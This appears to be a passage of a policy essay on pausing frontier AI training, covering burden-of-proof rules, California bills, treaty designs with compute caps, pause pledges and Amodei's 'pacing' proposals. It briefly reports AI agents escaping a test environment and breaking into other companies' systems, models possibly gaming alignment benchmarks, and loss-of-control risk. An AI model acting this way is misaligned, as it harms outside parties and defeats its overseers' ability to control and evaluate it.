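A regulator could narrow the gap with checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. It might approve a run up to a set amount of computation, then have testers examine the checkpoint before deciding whether training may continue. Each approval would then rest on tests of a slightly weaker version of the same model. But expensive chips would sit idle during the tests, and a dangerous ability could still emerge between two checkpoints. Developers also continue to train a model after the main run to shape its behaviour, so it would need testing again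 afterwards. Approval in stages would provide less than the guarantee PauseAI demands, but developers could meet the requirement far more easily.

### Whether the rule amounts to a ban

When Wasil proposed shifting the burden of proof in 2023, a reader replied that the rule amounted to a ban, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. The rule would make sense if engineers already knew that some kinds of model were safe and developers only had to show that they had built one of them, which is how building codes work. The reader also doubted that looser enforcement would help, since officials might demand thousands of pages that only large companies could afford to write, or accept proof of something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur.

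Advocates of licensing can reply that graded evidence is enough. Drug regulators approve medicines without certainty, and a developer under affirmative safety has to meet a risk limit, not rule out every failure. METR's reviews lend this some support, because the reviewers could identify weak steps and tell Anthropic how to improve them. But they judged the risk "very low" without giving a probability, so their work does not show that anyone could verify a limit of 1 in 100,000. Safety also gets harder to show as models improve. While a model is unable to do something dangerous, a developer can use tests to show that. Once it is able, the developer has to argue from safeguards or from what the model is inclined to do.

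In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that the evidence can be graded yet. Writing in September, after a series of incidents with misaligned models, she argues that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark. It is also hard to say with confidence how high the risk could get even a few months ahead, because nobody knows how suddenly AI that improves AI might become far more capable.

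Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases, because companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in a company could check the evaluators' reasoning. Her aim is shared technical standards, eventually enforced across the industry, including internationally. Those standards would give regulators a basis for licensing, but accepting her view means conceding much of the objection for now.

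Other advocates accept the objection but say it justifies a ban, because if nobody can say what would show that a system is safe, nobody knows that it is safe. PauseAI would support a ban if alignment proves impossible, and the 2025 superintelligence statement would keep its prohibition in place until scientists agree that development will be safe. This position is consistent, but it weakens the comparison with medicine, because a drug company knows which trials it has to run. Its advocates also have to show that the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks, since not knowing whether a system is safe does not show how dangerous it is.

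### From a safety determination to a court order

SB 1047, a California bill that nearly became law, would have restricted the training of powerful AI models without banning it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or expected to perform comparably. Before training one, a developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill many people. The developer would also have had to allow a margin for error and for later modifications.

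A developer that could make this "positive safety determination" was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. Without one, a developer could still train the model but had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely and follow a written safety protocol. The objection that a burden of proof must amount to a ban therefore did not apply to this bill.

Legislators later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and then dropped it. They also limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In a July 2024 letter, quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, Anthropic asked them to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance how they should prevent them. The August amendments moved in that direction. They required developers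 to take "reasonable care" instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" required by an earlier version, and they removed most of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm or imminent threat.

The final version still required precautions before training and prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a standard close to the OECD's test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill applied to models based on their cost and computation, without considering whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings.

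Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations led to SB 53 in 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety. Anthropic endorsed it and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they do not need approval to train a model. Other states have adopted or proposed similar rules on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California has since gone further with SB 813. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* explains that it provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models.

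Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block dangerous deployments. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company confirmed that the bill represented its published proposals.

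Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill puts the burden of proof on the government. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), before the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use, it would have to establish in federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent, and involves more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

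Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

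Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse of the government's substantial power to block models, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that officials can never use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on state laws and remained open to discussing the blocking power.

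The critics' preferred bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make it easier for the government to intervene. According to CFO Dive, the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development or deployment on its own written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would still not have to prove that no such risk exists.

A model that passed the test in the earlier example would still have a 2.2% chance of being unsafe, so it would fail an affirmative-safety rule that allowed only 1%. The company could probably release it under either federal bill, because a passing result would give officials little evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

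## How a pause would hold while the proof is missing

Under a strict burden of proof, a developer cannot start a training run until it shows that the run is safe. Its rivals might start theirs anyway, so a pause lasts only if something stops them too.

Nothing forced AI laboratories to pause in 2023, and none did in response to the Future of Life Institute's letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing its existing plans. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July. As the proposed six months ran out, Tegmark told the Guardian that many executives had privately wanted to pause but were caught in a "race to the bottom", in which no company could stop alone.

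If Tegmark was right about what executives wanted, trustworthy inspection might be enough, because each company would stop once it could see that the others had. The problem is harder if each company does best by continuing no matter what the others do, a situation economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that term for the laboratories' position. In that case, a joint pause lasts only while someone can punish a company that breaks it.

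### Three designs for a treaty

PauseAI proposes an international agency that would have to approve large training runs before they begin. If a developer's evidence of safety were inconclusive, the agency would refuse permission, so the burden of proof would stay on the developer. PauseAI would also track sales of the chips that developers need, to find unapproved runs, and restrict the publication of better training methods. The plan is weakest against a government that ignores the agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on which PauseAI bases its proposal, can inspect and report but relies on states to act on what it finds. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

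Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a more detailed plan for enforcement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China form a coalition and govern it through an executive council. They draw in other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions if necessary.
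2. Intelligence and police agencies locate existing AI chips using supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition tracks new chips as factories produce them.
3. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, must keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. Larger runs are illegal.
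5. The coalition bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

The hardware limit helps enforce the training limits. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore easily break the approval rule but would struggle to train anything at the prohibited scale.

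The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's figure and below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using R1. Because better methods would undermine the limit, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, as governments already do for nuclear and chemical weapons. That may be the hardest rule to enforce, since a new algorithm can be sent by email and is harder for inspectors to track than chips.

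Developers could not train models using more than 10^24 FLOP, whatever evidence of safety they offered. The halt would last until the alignment problem is solved, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues reject licensing for now because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory proposed in 2024, would require much less of governments at the outset. A network of government AI safety institutes would carry out mandatory audits of the models, security and management of developers working above a compute threshold. Training would have to pause only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. A government that doubts the danger could therefore sign, expecting that the pause would never come. But training would also continue after an inconclusive audit, so the burden of proof would return to the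 institutes, which would have to find evidence of danger.

### Yudkowsky on airstrikes and nuclear war

Any of these treaties could fail if a powerful country refused to comply. In his TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement, and that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to prevent large training runs.

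Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant conventional attacks by states, as the last step in enforcing an international agreement. He has also rejected violence by individuals. He wanted governments to state the threat openly so that others would know the consequence and avoid it.

Yudkowsky's critics replied that a conventional strike on a nuclear power could still start a nuclear war, and that he was accepting a well-understood danger to prevent a speculative one. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely each disaster is and how many people it would kill. If a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, and only people alive today count, then threatening a strike is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half of what it adds to the chance of nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at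 1% could accept at most two extra percentage points of nuclear risk, even if the ban worked perfectly. Yudkowsky could accept far more, because he thinks extinction is the most likely outcome without a ban.

### Rivals who keep training

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued in September 2026 that slowing down lets adversaries catch up (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over their Chinese rivals allows.

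That lead is short. Amodei has said it is rarely more than six to twelve months, and in 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would provide about six months. They also expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years. If developers need decades to prove safety, a pause by one country would not give them enough time, and MIRI does not claim it would.

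A unilateral pause could still last longer than these figures suggest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. If American progress stopped, Chinese progress would slow too. If it slowed by half, a six-month lead would last a year.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that if China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This makes a unilateral pause less risky, but it also means that training could restart because China refused, even though developers had not proved it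 was safe.

### What happens to chips and research during a pause

During a pause on training, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better methods. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and better methods also double what each operation achieves. The largest possible run would then become four times as powerful each year. After a six-month pause, the first new run could be twice as powerful as the last one before it. After a three-year pause, it could be 64 times as powerful, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between.

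MIRI's limits on research address half of this problem. If methods did not improve, the three-year jump would be eightfold instead of 64-fold. Regulators could also raise the cap in stages. Doubling it every three months would spread an eightfold increase over nine months and leave time for tests at each stage, provided everyone kept to the cap when the pause ended.

The political analyst Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. Others worry that progress would never resume. Barnett noted in 2023 that governments and scientists quickly lifted some moratoriums, such as the one on recombinant DNA, while others, such as the one on human cloning, became lasting bans. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a permanent halt unlikely because people will not forget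 a technology with such large benefits. Human cloning is a weak precedent for a permanent ban on AI because, unlike AI, it offered no prospect of curing most diseases.

AI researcher Nora Belrose raised a different objection in her 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Alignment researchers learn by trying methods on real models and seeing what fails. In her view, they achieved little when they had no capable models to work with, and a pause would put them back in a similar position.

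Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees with Belrose about 2023. He compares studying the models of that time for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight, and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Although Amodei opposes pausing, this is a good answer to Belrose's objection for a pause of that length. Her objection still has some force against a halt lasting decades, because the most dangerous behaviour may appear only in models that nobody has been allowed to train.

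### Who would control the chips

Barnett also argued that holding a pause indefinitely could require something like a world government. MIRI's plan doesn't go that far, but it would let two governments control who may train AI and use inspectors and intelligence agencies to enforce their decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that this creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the current course is riskier, because AI could itself help governments with mass surveillance and repression.

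Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each check that the other is not secretly training a model. Neither country would have much reason to object if the other used its new powers against its own citizens. The researchers hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually reduce the need for inspections. That would make the system less intrusive, but citizens would still need courts or legislatures to protect them from its misuse.

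### Promises to stop if everyone stops

Since about 2024, PauseAI has also asked company leaders for something they could grant without a treaty. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched through London to the offices of several AI companies, according to PauseAI (2026). They wanted each chief executive to support a "pause in principle", which PauseAI's *March Against the Machines* defines as pausing if every other company and country does so under independent audit.

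A separate campaign, Stop the AI Race, made a similar demand in San Francisco on 11 July. The novelist Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the crowd in the low hundreds. The marchers wanted the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory "credibly does the same".

By PauseAI's count, only Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had agreed by February. Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, came close. In a passage that Sloan quotes, it wrote that if reliable verification existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" provided other leading developers did too. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march, objected that expecting to pause is different from committing to it. In September, Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but that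 is not a promise to stop.

A promise to pause only if every rival does is easy to make, since a company can keep training until they have all stopped. The promise would still matter if it were binding and the companies could verify one another's conduct, because none of them would have to stop first. But it would leave the burden of proof where it is, since companies would be responding to their rivals and not to the evidence of safety.

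### What the companies have done on their own

OpenAI paused its own training in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced the decision. Pause advocates want developers to pause before such a failure happens.

In his September essay, Amodei cited that incident and how fast AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed "pacing", which he distinguished from halting. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, and democratic governments would help companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The United States would also seek agreements with China. Government help matters partly because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on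 safety* (2026), Amodei compared an international speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

Berkowitz reported that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed the essay within nine hours. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

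Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of a training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

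Forecasters have estimated how much delay these measures would cause. The superintelligence figures below come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others come from Lifland.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
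| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. They also cover only time, and Anthropic says it wants the six weeks mainly to protect its model from theft and improve its alignment. Even so, none of the measures comes near the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to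 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

The six-week delay comes closest to making training depend on proof of safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic stopped training because it had not met this condition. But Anthropic chose the standard, judges its own compliance and can change its mind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even the best of Anthropic's safety practices "still woefully inadequate".

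Amodei's proposed law would require companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model, and would let the government block training that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". That goes further than Anthropic's leaked bill, which covered only release and use. But Amodei's law would not require every company to prove safety before training, because a company could begin once it had filed its assessment, unless officials blocked the training.

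Some who want a much longer slowdown would not make it depend on safety cases either. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects commercial pressure to lead auditors to approve weak cases, and companies to continue "with a stamp of approval". He prefers rules that don't require anyone to judge safety, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. His prediction is a serious problem for advocates of a burden of proof, because the rule stops training only if reviewers are willing to reject inadequate cases.

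### A proposed ban and a lawsuit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to stop work on prohibited systems, and which systems are prohibited would depend largely on how officials read the list of traits. The article objects that the list already covers existing AI. Congress has not passed the bill. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

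On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

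If Public Citizen and its allies win, the five companies would have to stop, but developers outside the case could continue. Until then, the companies don't have to prove anything, because in an ordinary civil case the plaintiffs must show that their claims are more likely true than not. California also lets private plaintiffs sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so Public Citizen and its allies may have to prove such a loss before the court considers whether frontier AI is safe.
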